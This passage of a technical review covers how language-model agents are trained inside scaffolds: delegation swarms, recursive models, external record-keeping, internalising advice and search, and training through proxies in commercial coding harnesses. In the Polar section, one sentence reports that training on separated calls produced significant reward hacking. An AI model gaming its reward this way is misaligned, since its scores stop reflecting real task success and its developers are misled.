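BrowseComp tests search for hard-to-find facts online, and WideSearch tests the collection of large sets of facts. The swarm raised the BrowseComp score by 17.8 points, but a simple rule for discarding history raised it by 14.3 without any subagents. Much of the swarm's benefit on BrowseComp may therefore come from keeping each context short. Moonshot also describes the swarm as a form of context management, because subagents return only relevant results.

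The swarm's speed is harder to match with a memory rule. The swarm reached a given score on WideSearch 3 to 4.5 times faster than a single agent. This speedup measures waiting time, not total computation, which the critical-steps metric also largely leaves out.

Moonshot reports that accuracy and parallel work rose together during training, but gives no benchmark score for the orchestrator with the same subagents before training. Running many subagents at once does not guarantee that the work is divided well. *SwarmBench* (2026) tested several models as orchestrators. Kimi K2.5 ran the most subagents at once but saved no more time than Claude Sonnet 4.6, which ran slightly fewer.

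Trained delegation may be more common than published accounts suggest. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey, found that K2.5 was the only industrial system in its pool that disclosed this kind of training. According to Moonshot's product material, the later K2.6 raises the maximum number of subagents from 100 to 300 and the maximum number of coordinated steps from 1,500 to 4,000.

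### Recursive language models

*Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) proposes a design in which the model delegates by writing code. The scaffold stores the user's prompt as a variable in a Python session and shows the model only the prompt's length, a short extract and instructions for reading it. The model writes code that searches the text, splits it and calls a language model on the pieces. A short loop can start thousands of calls, whereas an ordinary orchestrator has to write out each subagent's task. The results also stay in variables, so neither they nor the full prompt fill the model's context window.

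| GPT-5 with | Code questions | BrowseComp-Plus | OOLONG | OOLONG-Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole prompt in the context | 24.0 | 0.0 | 44.0 | 0.1 |
| Compaction | 58.0 | 70.5 | 46.0 | 0.1 |
| OpenCode, with the prompt in a file | 64.0 | 94.0 | 52.0 | 4.8 |
| Recursive design, without calls to other models | 58.0 | 88.0 | 36.0 | 43.9 |
| Recursive design, with one level of calls | 62.0 | 91.3 | 56.0 | 58.0 |

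OpenCode, an ordinary coding agent, did about as well as the recursive design on three of the four tests once the prompt was in a file. The exception is OOLONG-Pairs, where the answer depends on nearly every pair of entries in the input. Its prompts of about 32,000 tokens fit easily in GPT-5's context window, so the difficulty is the number of comparisons. Compaction is also a weak baseline, because the much smaller GPT-5-nano wrote the summaries.

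Most of this ability comes from prompting. *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (2026) prints one version of the system prompt, which lists the functions for calling models and instructs the model to pass long text to them in slices. Zhang, Kraska and Khattab also trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to imitate 1,000 runs by a much larger one. This training did not involve reinforcement learning, and it improved the small model's scores by a median of 28% across the four tests.

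### The case for leaving the records to software

*Harness-1* (Jiang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) argues that training a model to manage its own records wastes reinforcement learning. A search agent has to judge what to look for and remember what it has seen, kept and checked, but software can keep those records more reliably. If the model does both jobs, a poor final score doesn't show whether it searched badly or forgot what it found.

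Harness-1 is a search model with 20 billion weights that collects up to 30 documents for another model to use in an answer.

| The scaffold keeps | The model decides |
|---|---|
| A pool of documents, shortened and without duplicates | What to search for and which documents to read |
| The output list, with four levels of importance | What to add, remove or promote |
| The full text of everything retrieved | What to reread |
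| An index of names and dates that documents share | Which connection to follow |
| The results of checks on claims | Which claims to check |
| The search history and remaining budget | When to change direction or stop |

After the first successful search, the scaffold puts the eight best-ranked results on the output list, and the model then improves the list. Without these initial results, many early attempts at a hard question would end with the same empty list and give no training signal.

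The model first imitated 899 runs by GPT-5.4 in the same scaffold, then trained with reinforcement learning on 3,453 questions about company filings. The reward, given at the end, credits relevant documents on the final list and those found along the way, penalizes finding an answer document but leaving it off the list, and adds a bonus for using a variety of tools. Without the bonus, the model mostly launched more searches, and its recall (the share of relevant documents on the final list) levelled off at about 53%, whereas it reached about 60% with the bonus.

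| Model | Average recall on eight benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.4% |
| Harness-1, 20 billion weights | 73.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 70.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 68.8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 64.7% |
| Tongyi DeepResearch, 30 billion weights | 61.6% |
| Context-1, 20 billion weights | 60.3% |
| Search-R1, 32 billion weights | 28.9% |
| gpt-oss-20b, the model Harness-1 started from | 26.2% |

The commercial models ran in a different scaffold, built for Context-1. Jiang and colleagues estimate that running the same model in their own scaffold adds about 4 points, which is more than Harness-1's lead over GPT-5.4. Context-1 is the most relevant comparison for the argument because it is the same size as Harness-1 and its developers trained it to edit its own context. Harness-1 beat it by almost 13 points with fewer training questions, but the two models also differ in their demonstrations and rewards.

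Jiang and colleagues take the results on unfamiliar benchmarks as the clearest evidence for their design. But their claim that external records help a model generalise depends on which model Harness-1 is compared with. Its average lead over Context-1 was 7.9 points on the four benchmarks related to its training and 17.0 on the four others. Its average lead over Tongyi DeepResearch was 16.6 points on the related benchmarks and 6.2 on the others.

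They also switched off all the special record-keeping without retraining the model. On 100 BrowseComp-Plus questions, recall fell by 12.2%, to 51.3%, so the model kept most of the skill it had learned while using the records. Turning off one part, the removal of near-identical documents, raised recall by 4.6%.

### Where the two approaches agree

MemAct and Harness-1 both keep the full transcript out of the context and let the trained model judge what matters. The model chooses which records to delete in MemAct and which documents to keep in Harness-1. In both cases, a program carries out the choice and enforces the limits. Context-Folding, Kimi K2.5 and Harness-1 added rewards or penalties for how the agent worked, because rewarding only the result led to poor habits.

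The systems differ mainly in how they handle text that leaves the context. MemAct discards it, so a bad deletion is permanent, while Harness-1 stores the full text and lets the model reread it. Recursive language models also keep the original outside the context. The two approaches may converge, since Zhang, Shu and colleagues suggest extending MemAct with selective retrieval from an external store. The model would still decide what to remove, but it could retrieve removed text if it needed it later.

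## What a model keeps when the scaffold is removed

The most direct test of internalisation is to train a model with part of a scaffold, then remove that part and measure the model again. In one such test, Harness-1 kept most of its search skill when its developers switched off the records it had used in training.

Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning through Internalization*, give a strict definition of success. Call the original model h_θ, and let P(h_θ) be a slower system that calls it many times, such as a search program. A model with new weights θ′ has internalised that system if

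h_θ′(x) = P(h_θ)(x) for every input x

and it takes less time than the system. Nobody can check an agent on every input, so experimenters compare average scores. Comparing the trained model on its own with the original model inside the scaffold shows how much of the benefit survived. The trained model also needs a comparison with one that had the same training but never had the scaffold part, because further training usually raises scores anyway.

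### Advice that disappears after training

*PATS* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gave weak models written advice during training so that they would succeed often enough to learn, and removed the advice afterwards. The models were Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion and 7 billion weights, trained on ALFWorld, the text-based household game, and on WebShop, a simulated online shop.

The collection of advice started empty. After each batch of attempts, a second model with fixed weights proposed edits to the advice. When the trained model rarely succeeded at a type of task, the second model could add concrete guidance. At intermediate success rates it mainly revised the advice, and once success was reliable it could no longer make the advice longer. The aim was a success rate near 50%, where the outcomes of attempts at the same task vary most.

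On ALFWorld, removing the advice after training changed the smaller model's success rate from 79.1% to 80.7% and the larger model's from 90.0% to 89.3%. That alone doesn't prove that the models had absorbed the advice, because the method had already reduced it during training. A control run with the smaller model is better evidence. It used the same warm-up, in which the model imitated runs that followed written advice, but no advice during reinforcement learning. It reached 73.6%, so advice during reinforcement learning added about 7 points that remained after the advice was removed. Without the warm-up, the full method scored 47.9%, below the 67.9% from ordinary GRPO.

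A smaller test by Shi and colleagues, covering only two games, suggests that the transfer can be partial. They trained two copies of a model for 50 steps, one with a fixed set of advice and one without. With no advice at test time, the copy trained with advice succeeded 23.0% of the time and the other 17.7%, a difference smaller than the spread between runs. Giving the first copy its advice back raised its success rate to 34.4%.

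### Choosing when to help

Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SkillScaffold*, had Qwen3-8B write its own advice, in the form of short notes called skills. For each training task, the model makes four attempts without help and then writes four candidate notes based on what happened. Trying out every note in the environment would be slow, so the training program instead calculates how each note would change the probability of the text the model has already written. For a note *s* and an attempt τ with *T* tokens, the change is

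d(s, τ) = (1/T) Σₜ [ log π_θ(uₜ | s, τ_<t) − log π_θ(uₜ | τ_<t) ]

where uₜ is the token at position *t* and τ_<t is everything before it. If the four attempts include both successes and failures, the value of the note is

U(s) = ½ × (average d over successes) − ½ × (average d over failures)

Suppose a note raises the average log-probability of the successful attempts by 0.10 and lowers that of the failed ones by 0.06. Its value is then 0.05 + 0.03 = 0.08. If the best note's value is above zero, the program adds it to four further attempts. Otherwise, those attempts also run without a note. On WebShop, only about 12% of tasks received a note.

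One ALFWorld task was to put a clean bar of soap on a countertop. In its early attempts, the model didn't clean the soap. Adding a note that included this step made all four of the next attempts succeed, and a later version of the model cleaned the soap without any note.

To measure this more generally, Zhong and colleagues picked training tasks where notes had helped early on, then retested them later without notes. Success rose by 65.0 percentage points on ScienceWorld (simulated science experiments), 29.6 on ALFWorld, 19.7 on WebShop and 16.6 on τ²-Bench (customer-service tasks). The 95% interval for WebShop starts at zero.

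These gains overstate the effect of the notes because the model had trained on these tasks, and ordinary reinforcement learning would probably have raised its success on many of them too. In another version, the model learned to write notes but never received them during its attempts. It scored 90.3% on ALFWorld's test tasks and 41.5% on WebShop's, compared with 94.8% and 45.1% for the full method. By this comparison, using the notes in training added about 4 points on each benchmark.

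With other methods, a model can come to depend on advice. SkillRL retrieves notes from a growing library for every task, and Evolving-RL trains a model to extract notes from experience and to use them. The SkillRL and PATS results below come from Shi and colleagues, and the Evolving-RL results from Zhong and colleagues.

| Method | Weights | Benchmark | With notes | Notes removed | GRPO, never any notes |
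|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PATS | 1.5 billion | ALFWorld | 79.1% | 80.7% | 67.9% |
| PATS | 7 billion | ALFWorld | 90.0% | 89.3% | 71.7% |
| PATS | 1.5 billion | WebShop | 59.5% | 56.3% | 52.8% |
| PATS | 7 billion | WebShop | 78.2% | 78.4% | 57.6% |
| SkillRL | 1.5 billion | ALFWorld | 71.9% | 47.4% | 67.9% |
| SkillRL | 7 billion | ALFWorld | 91.4% | 84.8% | 71.7% |
| Evolving-RL | 8 billion | WebShop | 41.8% | 27.7% | 36.5% |
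| Evolving-RL | 8 billion | ALFWorld | 74.8% | 77.0% | 85.6% |

The small SkillRL model lost 24.5 points without its notes and scored far below a model that had never had any. The 7-billion-weight version lost less than 7 points and still scored higher than GRPO. Evolving-RL became dependent on its notes on WebShop but not on ALFWorld. Training a model with part of a scaffold therefore doesn't guarantee that it will learn to work without that part. PATS and SkillScaffold reduce or withhold help as the model improves, which may be why their models did better without it.

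### Procedures tried out in a scaffold first

*EvoIn* (Dou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used a temporary scaffold to find better procedures, then trained the model to follow them in its original scaffold. The model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, worked on long documents through six simple actions, such as searching the text, reading a range of lines and running code. For each of 23 kinds of task, a stronger model improved the scaffold's instructions and workflow. Some improved versions had the model check a document's length first, read short documents in full and search only the long ones.

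The next step was to collect the model's fully correct runs in the improved scaffolds. The reasoning in these runs often referred to instructions that the original scaffold lacked, so another model, GLM-5.2, rewrote each run to remove those references but keep the procedure. A program then replayed each rewritten run in the original scaffold to check that every action worked. Finally, Qwen learned to imitate 12,035 rewritten runs, without reinforcement learning.

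All the scores below come from the original scaffold. The new benchmarks were not among the sources of the training data.

| Runs that the model imitated | Familiar kinds of task | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.0% | 19.0% |
| From the original scaffold | 37.8% | 18.4% |
| From the improved scaffolds, not rewritten | 45.0% | 19.7% |
| From the improved scaffolds, rewritten | 46.8% | 28.2% |
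| The same method with Qwen also improving the scaffolds and rewriting the runs | 42.0% | 18.9% |

Imitating the same number of successful runs from the original scaffold added less than 2 points on familiar tasks and nothing on new ones, so the improved procedures account for most of the gain. Rewriting the runs made little difference on familiar tasks but was essential for new ones. In one case, the output of the model trained on unrewritten runs cited a nonexistent instruction as the reason for its first step, and the model then called a tool it did not have. That model ran out of turns on 19.4% of the new benchmark questions, compared with 6.1% for the model trained on rewritten runs.

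When Qwen did all the work itself, it gained 6 points on familiar tasks and nothing on the new benchmarks, though it had only about half as many runs to imitate. GLM-5.2 may have added some of its own reasoning to the runs it rewrote, in which case part of the gain they produced on the new benchmarks came from a stronger teacher rather than the scaffold. These comparisons also leave out the original model's score inside the improved scaffolds, so they don't show what share of the scaffolds' benefit the training preserved.

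### An image generator and the agent around it

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) applied the same idea to a text-to-image model in *Internalizing Agent Experience into Diffusion Model Weights via On-Policy Context Distillation*. An agent around the generator rewrites the user's request as a more detailed prompt, checks the image and tries again if necessary. The agent also collects skills, which here are notes on how to write a better first prompt.

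A diffusion model creates an image by starting from random noise and removing it over several steps. The training method is a form of context distillation. The teacher sees both the user's request *q* and the agent's final prompt *p*, while the student sees only the request. At each of *K* steps, both predict how the student's half-finished image xₖ should change, and training reduces the difference between their predictions:

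L = (1/K) Σₖ ‖ u_student(xₖ, q) − u_teacher(xₖ, q, p) ‖²

As in Xiaomi's training with teacher models, the student learns from its own attempts. The scores below are averages over four benchmarks.

| Generator | On its own | In the agent, no skills | In the agent, with skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60.5 | 79.3 | 81.8 |
| After training | 65.1 | 82.3 | 84.2 (newly learned skills) |

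After training, the agent averaged 82.3 across four benchmarks without skills, slightly more than the 81.8 it had averaged with skills before training. The increase came from R2I-Bench, where the score rose by 4.3 points. On the other three benchmarks, the trained agent without skills scored slightly lower than the original with them.

The "skill-free" agent still rewrites prompts, checks images and retries. On its own, the trained generator gained 4.6 points, about a fifth of the 21.3 points that the full agent had added to the original generator. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their method captures what the agent put into its prompts, but not the benefit of checking images or choosing among several. The content of the prompts did matter, since the trained generator averaged only 61.1 when the teacher received a prompt written for a different request.

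### Search that a model of the same size could not absorb

Search scaffolds were harder to replace. In *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations*, Gai, Block and Risteski (2026) put a small model inside a search program, recorded the searches, and trained a student model of the same size to imitate them. At test time, the student had to write out the whole search by itself.

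One task was to write Dyck sequences, strings of brackets in which every opening bracket has a matching closing bracket in the right order. For instance, "([])" is valid and "([)]" is not. The scaffold lets the model propose the next bracket, then uses a checker to estimate how promising the string is. If V(s) is the estimated chance of finishing correctly from the current string, and V(s, a) is the chance after adding bracket *a*, the program backtracks with probability

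max( ε, 1 − V(s, a)/V(s) )

where ε is a small minimum. If a bracket lowers the chance of success from 0.6 to 0.15, the program backtracks 75% of the time.

The other task was Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes a box onto a target. The researchers tested both the backtracking method and A* search on it. A* keeps a list of positions it could explore and always continues from the one with the lowest sum of moves made so far and distance left to the target. At each position, the search considered only the two moves to which the model gave the highest probability.

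The A* scaffold solved 99% of puzzles like those used in training and 98% of puzzles that tended to need longer solutions. Training the original model on the search records changed its score little. A new model of the same size, trained only on the records, did worse than the original. Neither twenty times as many records nor longer training closed the gap for models trained on the backtracking records.

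Gai and colleagues then changed the size of the student, the complexity of the scaffold and the length of the reasoning.

- **Larger students** did better. The largest ones overtook the backtracking scaffold on Sokoban. With A*, the gap shrank from 65 points to 13, but no student closed it.
- **A simpler scaffold** was easier to imitate. When a checker spotted a wrong bracket, this one deleted the last four and let the model try again. The student learned to request the deletion itself, although a program still carried it out. It scored 97.0% on familiar sequences, while the scaffold with a perfect checker scored 99.6%. On sequences with an unfamiliar mix of brackets, the scores were 67.7% and 87.3%.
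- **Longer reasoning** closed the gap on arithmetic problems with 20 operations, but only once the model had learned to write out at least 19 of the 20 steps. With fewer steps, it did much worse than the same model inside a scaffold that checked each step.

The checkers make these results harder to interpret. The perfect checker for Sokoban, for example, runs its own search to see whether a puzzle can still be solved. A student without the checker has lost a source of correct information as well as a search procedure, and imitating the records may not replace that information.

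An experiment on competition mathematics avoids this problem because its scaffold has no checker. Qwen3-1.7B first writes several solutions independently. The same model then reads these solutions in small groups and writes a new one for each group, repeating this until only one is left. Each solution takes one call, so three rounds with groups of four take 64 + 16 + 4 + 1 = 85 calls in total.

The model alone solved about 31% of the test problems, and the 85-call scaffold solved 43.6%. The students levelled off at about 36%. They recovered most of the benefit of small trees, but their accuracy collapsed once the trees had three levels.

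The main training method was LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small set of added ones. Increasing the number of added weights (the LoRA rank) raised the score by only 2.2 points, and training every weight in the model made little difference either. A student with 4 billion weights scored higher than the scaffold, and Gai and colleagues conclude that the student needs to be a larger model. But a 4-billion-weight model is probably already better at mathematics, so its score doesn't show that it learned to reproduce the scaffold's method.

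The record of a large search can also be too long to learn from. QED-Nano, a small model for mathematical proofs, showed no clear benefit from scaffolds of up to seven calls. A 40-call scaffold helped, but its full record was about 1.4 million tokens long, more than five times the model's context window.

### A theorem about searching a graph

Gai and colleagues also prove that, under a standard assumption, some scaffolds can compute things that the model cannot compute alone. Their example is reachability, the problem of deciding whether a graph (a set of points joined by one-way arrows) contains a path from one given point to another.

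Suppose a graph has six points and the arrows A→B, A→C, C→D, D→F and E→F, and the question is whether A leads to F. The model only has to look up one entry in a table to report whether a particular arrow exists. The scaffold runs a breadth-first search. It keeps a list of the points it has visited and, in each round, checks for arrows from the points it has just reached to any unvisited point.

| Round | Searching from | Arrows checked | New points | Visited so far |
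|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 5 | B, C | A, B, C |
| 2 | B, C | 6 | D | A, B, C, D |
| 3 | D | 2 | F | A, B, C, D, F |
| 4 | F | 1 | None | A, B, C, D, F |

After 14 checks there is nothing new to explore. The visited list includes F but not E, so A leads to F but not to E. A graph with N points needs at most N² checks, and the lists grow only in proportion to N.

The student gets the whole table at once and has to answer without the scaffold. The theorem describes what it can do in terms of three classes of problems:

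- **AC⁰** contains problems that circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates can solve with a fixed number of layers, however long the input. The number of gates can grow only as fast as some fixed power of the input length. Looking up one arrow is in AC⁰.
- **TC⁰** also allows gates that report whether most of their inputs are 1. Under standard assumptions about numerical precision, one pass through a transformer with a fixed number of layers cannot solve anything outside TC⁰.
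- **NL** contains problems that a machine can solve by guessing, with a working memory that grows only with the logarithm of the input length. For reachability, it can guess one arrow after another and remember only its current position and the number of steps taken. The answer is yes if some series of guesses reaches the target.

Reachability is one of the hardest problems in NL, in the sense that a simple AC⁰ circuit can turn any other NL problem into a reachability question. If a TC⁰ circuit could decide reachability for every graph, TC⁰ would contain all of NL. The theorem assumes that it does not, as researchers widely believe. Under this assumption, no transformer of fixed depth and polynomial size can answer every reachability question in one pass.

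A short chain of reasoning does not change this. The theorem allows the student to write about *c* × log₂(n + 1) tokens for an input of length *n* and any constant *c*. A graph with 1,000 points has a table of about a million entries, so with *c* = 1 the student may write 20 tokens. If each token had two possible values, there would be 2²⁰, or about a million, possible chains. A circuit could check all of them at once and answer yes if any valid chain ended in yes. This adds only two layers, so the student is still limited to TC⁰. A larger vocabulary gives many more possible chains, but their number still grows only polynomially with the input length.

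The theorem does not cover long reasoning. In a long enough chain of thought, a model can carry out breadth-first search, writing down the visited points as it goes. Models such as DeepSeek-R1 write tens of thousands of tokens, and Gai and colleagues cite work on how long chains of thought can run standard graph searches. The theorem also concerns graphs of unlimited size, but a model could learn to answer every question about graphs with six points.

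For the same reasons, the theorem doesn't directly explain the experiments. It rules out students of any size if their depth is fixed, yet larger students often closed the gap on puzzles of a fixed size. The students in the experiments could also write out the entire search, which is usually far more text than the theorem allows. Those that failed may have done so because small models make mistakes in long records, or because they had no checker.

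Another limit is that all the students learned by imitation. Gai and colleagues defend this choice by citing a proof that imitation is optimal when the student has enough capacity. But they also cite research showing that imitation can fail when the student lacks capacity, and they believe this happened here. Reinforcement learning on the student's own attempts might have recovered more of the benefit.

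### Removing the reasoning one step at a time

In other cases, suitable weights exist but ordinary training fails to find them. Tsilivis and colleagues trained small transformers to add a series of numbers modulo *n*, as on a clock face with *n* hours. The models failed when trained only on the final answer, but learned when the training examples included every intermediate total. The researchers then removed these totals one at a time, starting with the earliest, until the model gave only the answer. Many of the resulting models were more than 95% accurate on series of up to 25 numbers.

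Even a model with a single layer could succeed. For a given number of weights, wider models did better than deeper ones, so the models had probably learned a shortcut that handles many numbers in parallel, rather than simply moving the 25 steps into successive layers.

Clocks with 11 or 13 hours were harder to learn than clocks with 14, 15 or 16. A possible reason is that a position on a 15-hour clock can be worked out from two smaller clocks with 3 and 5 hours. Eleven is prime, so an 11-hour clock can't be split this way.

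Tsilivis and colleagues also prove that gradual removal can work for a problem called parity. The input is a string of bits, and the answer is whether a hidden selection of them contains an odd number of 1s. Suppose the input is 1, 0, 1, 1 and the hidden selection is the first, third and fourth bits. The running answers are 1, then 0, then 1. The model first learns to write all three. The next phase removes the first running answer, so the model has to work out the second from the input. It has already learned which bit gives the first answer, so it needs to add only one more bit. The last phase removes the second answer as well.

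There are 5,200,300 ways to choose a hidden set of 12 bits from 25, and training on final answers alone gives little indication of which bits matter. The proof shows that a simplified one-layer transformer trained with gradual removal will, with high probability, find the right bits in a reasonable time and then answer correctly for every input. It relies on fixing part of the network in advance to suit the problem.

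In the clock experiments, where the models had to learn everything, far fewer of the models whose written steps were gradually removed stayed above 95% accuracy when the test numbers came from a different distribution. Models that wrote their steps did almost as well as before. Tsilivis and colleagues conclude that, by their own strict definition, the models without written steps had not exactly internalised the procedure. Similarly, EvoIn's unrewritten runs helped on familiar tasks but almost nowhere else.

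### Know-how compared with search

These results may mean that written know-how moves into the weights more readily than open-ended search does. The image-generator experiment gives some support for this within a single model. Training roughly made up for the loss of the agent's skills, but it replaced only a small part of the whole agent, which also included checks and retries. In the mathematics experiment, student models recovered most of the benefit of a few calls, but not of 85 calls.

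Some of the evidence points the other way. The small SkillRL model had written know-how throughout its training and did badly when it was removed. On WISE, an image benchmark that tests whether pictures reflect factual knowledge, the agent without skills raised the original generator's score from 42.9 to 78.0, probably in part because its prompts supplied facts. The trained generator reached only 50.0 on its own, so most of that gain did not transfer, even though much of it may have come from know-how. Search can also transfer when a model has room to search, as when o1 learned in training to change its approach.

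The experiments also differ in ways that favour know-how. The written notes often added only a few points, so a model had less to make up for without them than without a large search. Most of the successes with notes used reinforcement learning and models with billions of weights, while the search puzzles used imitation and models with less than a million. Imitation can't be the whole explanation, because EvoIn used it successfully. None of these studies used the same method to train one model on both a set of notes and a search program that had initially helped it as much as the notes did.

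A narrower explanation fits more of the evidence. Notes change what a model knows at the start of a run but leave the run itself much the same. A search program changes the run by giving the model many fresh starts, keeping a reliable record of what it has tried, and often adding a checker with its own information. To replace the program, the model needs enough room to reason and enough skill to keep an accurate record, and it may still lack the checker's information.

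Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From History to State*, divide the work similarly. They keep the base model fixed and train a small LoRA module for each family of tasks, first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning. The module learns the procedure, while ordinary code tracks the state of the task, such as which object the agent is holding and where it has already looked. At each step, the model sees a short summary of that state, the latest observation and the previous step, but not long instructions or the full history.

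With Qwen3-8B, this system succeeded on 89.6% of unfamiliar ALFWorld tasks. It used about 3,000 tokens per game, compared with 34,000 for a ReAct prompt that kept the full history. The tracking code stayed on during testing, so the result doesn't show whether the model could have tracked the state without it. The code also needs separate rules for each family of tasks, although Xie and colleagues had a language model draft them for WebShop.

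## Models and scaffolds developed together

The tracking code in Xie and colleagues' system remained in use after training, as does most of the scaffold in a commercial agent. A developer can train a model in the same scaffold that users will run it in, with the same tools, prompts and compaction rules. *Agent Lightning v1.0*, from Microsoft and three universities, calls this "harnessed agentic RL".

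Training programs usually ran the control loop themselves, so to train a model in Claude Code, a developer would have had to rebuild Claude Code's loop inside the training program. This is difficult for a large product and may be impossible without its source code.

### Recording the calls to the model

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Polar*, got round this with a proxy, a program that sits between the scaffold and the model. Every scaffold sends its requests to some network address, and a setting can redirect them to the proxy. For each request, the proxy does four things:

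1. It identifies whose format the request uses, such as Anthropic's, OpenAI's or Google's.
2. It translates the request for the server that runs the model in training.
3. It saves the exact tokens of the prompt and the reply, with the probability of each token in the reply.
4. It translates the reply back into the original format and returns it to the scaffold.

Claude Code can therefore run one of Alibaba's Qwen models without changes to its code. The training program needs only the saved calls and the final score. *ClawGym II*, another 2026 system, uses the same approach, on the grounds that a model may perform poorly in a capable scaffold it has not trained with.

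When the training program ran the loop, each prompt was the previous prompt plus the model's action and the result,

pₜ = (pₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ)

so a rollout formed one continuous text. A proxy sees only pairs of prompts and replies, (p₁, a₁), (p₂, a₂) and so on, and the scaffold may have rewritten the history between them. Polar joins two calls only if the later prompt begins with the whole of the earlier one, so compaction or a subagent starts a new training record. In one comparison, joining calls in this way reduced 1,185 training updates to 218 and cut the time from 189.5 minutes to 35.2. When Xu and colleagues kept every call separate and gave each one the run's final reward, they saw significant reward hacking.

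The mismatch between text and tokens described earlier can also split a record. In an example from *Agent Lightning v1.0*, the model writes "having" as the tokens "h" and "aving", but the software later tokenizes the same word as "hav" and "ing".

These accidental splits can distort what the model learns. Suppose one attempt succeeds and its text splits into three records, while another fails and stays as one record. The average reward is 1/2 over the two attempts but 3/4 over the four records. Using the average over records lowers the credit for success from 0.5 to 0.25 and raises the penalty for failure from 0.5 to 0.75 (before any division by the standard deviation).

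*Agent Lightning* used about 6,000 training tasks to raise Qwen3.5-9B's score on SWE-bench Verified from 41.8% to 56.4%, with mini-SWE-agent as the scaffold. Xu and colleagues used 293 tasks to train four copies of the smaller Qwen3.5-4B, each in a different coding scaffold, and tested each copy in its training scaffold.

| Scaffold | Before training | After training | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
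| Codex | 3.8% | 26.4% | 22.6 |
| Claude Code | 29.8% | 34.6% | 4.8 |
| Qwen Code | 34.6% | 35.2% | 0.6 |
| Pi | 34.2% | 40.4% | 6.2 |

Xu and colleagues attribute the large gain in Codex to the scaffold's unfamiliar tool formats and its way of submitting patches. Even after training, the model did worse in Codex than the untrained model did in Pi. Much of the gain may therefore have come from the model learning to use Codex to apply repair skills it already had. Xu and colleagues did not test any trained copy in another scaffold, so their results don't show how much of each gain would have carried over.

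### What developers disclose

*KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) lists Claude Code, Codex, OpenHands, OpenClaw and the much simpler mini-SWE-agent among the scaffolds in which its developers trained their coding model. *Multi-Harness Reinforcement Learning for Coding Agents* (Le, Cheng et al., 2026) cites Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 as another model whose training varied the scaffold's configuration. OpenAI says it trained GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to work through compaction, but this does not establish that the training took place in the complete Codex product.

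Anthropic plausibly trains its models in Claude Code, and OpenAI in Codex, but this is an assumption for any model whose developer has not said so. A model's good score in a scaffold is only weak evidence that it was trained there. Xu and colleagues suggest that Qwen started well in Qwen Code because it already suited that scaffold, but it started almost equally well in Pi, which gave it only a shell and commands to read, edit and write files.

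### A code interpreter that resets

A model can learn to rely on details of the scaffold it trained in. In *Evaluating Agents Across Runtime Contracts*, May, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) studied one such detail, whether a Python interpreter keeps the agent's variables between turns. With a persistent interpreter, an agent can store a table in a variable and use it on the next turn, but if the interpreter resets, the agent has to rebuild the table. Progress on the task itself carries over between turns in both cases.

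In the main task, the agent inspects 40 to 65 items with hidden properties, then chooses the most valuable set it can within a weight limit. For each of 1,000 training tasks, the researchers collected one demonstration with each interpreter. They trained one copy of Qwen3-8B to imitate the demonstrations from the persistent interpreter and another to imitate those from the resetting interpreter, then ran each copy with each interpreter on 25 new tasks. They also varied the number of tool calls the agent could make in one turn. A score of 1 means the agent found the best possible set.

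| Trained with | Tested with | Up to 80 calls per turn | Up to 25 calls per turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persistent | Persistent | 0.77 | 0.66 |
| Persistent | Resetting | 0.61 | 0.07 |
| Resetting | Resetting | 0.51 | 0.26 |
| Resetting | Persistent | 0.23 | 0.12 |

With 80 calls per turn, the model trained with persistent variables mostly wasted effort when the interpreter reset. In an average of 3.8 turns per run, its code failed because it referred to a variable that no longer existed. The model then rebuilt its table and used 4.4 times as many tokens as with the persistent interpreter.

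With the lower limit, this waste caused the agent to fail. Suppose there are 60 items and the agent writes a loop to inspect them all. The scaffold stops the loop after 25 calls, and the reset deletes the unfinished table. The agent then has to start over, whereas with a persistent interpreter it could continue from item 26. The mismatched agent averaged 681 inspections per run but saw only about 26 different items, and it used up all 40 turns in 23 of the 25 runs. The items it had inspected contained a set worth 71% of the best possible value, so it had seen enough to do far better than 0.07.

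May and colleagues then changed the resetting interpreter to keep variables after an interrupted turn. This eliminated the missing-variable errors after interruptions but recovered only 17% of the lost quality. Naming the surviving variables made the agent restart much less often but did not improve its score. The prompt still described a resetting interpreter, which may have discouraged the agent from using those variables.

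The model trained with resets also did worse when its variables persisted, even though keeping them removes nothing it had during training. The prompt matters here too, because the researchers changed its instructions and examples to match each interpreter. The two sets of demonstrations differed in length, so comparing one model across interpreters is safer than comparing the two models.

When the researchers repeated the training with Mistral and Llama models, the lower limit again widened the gap between interpreters. They found no clear sign of this effect on two other kinds of task. The size of the collapse therefore depends on the task, especially on whether the limit interrupts work the agent could otherwise have resumed. All the models learned by imitation, so the experiment doesn't show whether reinforcement learning produces the same dependence.

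### Training in several scaffolds

The KAT-Coder developers trained their model in several scaffolds to prevent this sort of dependence. According to their report, a model trained in only one scaffold may learn "how to solve the task under that particular harness's interface conventions". For example, it may come to depend on how the scaffold orders the history.

Le and colleagues tested training across scaffolds under controlled conditions. They took a Qwen3-8B model already trained to imitate coding runs and trained it further on 5,543 recorded attempts at 183 tasks in Aider, OpenHands, Qwen Code and SWE-agent. They then tested it in those four scaffolds and in a minimal one it had not trained in.

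They also compared two ways of calculating the advantage. Suppose half the attempts at a task use OpenHands and all succeed, while the other half use Aider and all fail. If the program compares attempts only within a scaffold, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing. If it compares them across scaffolds, the successes get +1 and the failures −1. The model then gets more feedback, but some of it reflects which scaffold was easier to use.

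| Change in SWE-bench Verified score | Four training scaffolds | Unseen scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison within each scaffold | +0.48 points | −0.03 points |
| Comparison across scaffolds | +0.77 points | +0.13 points |

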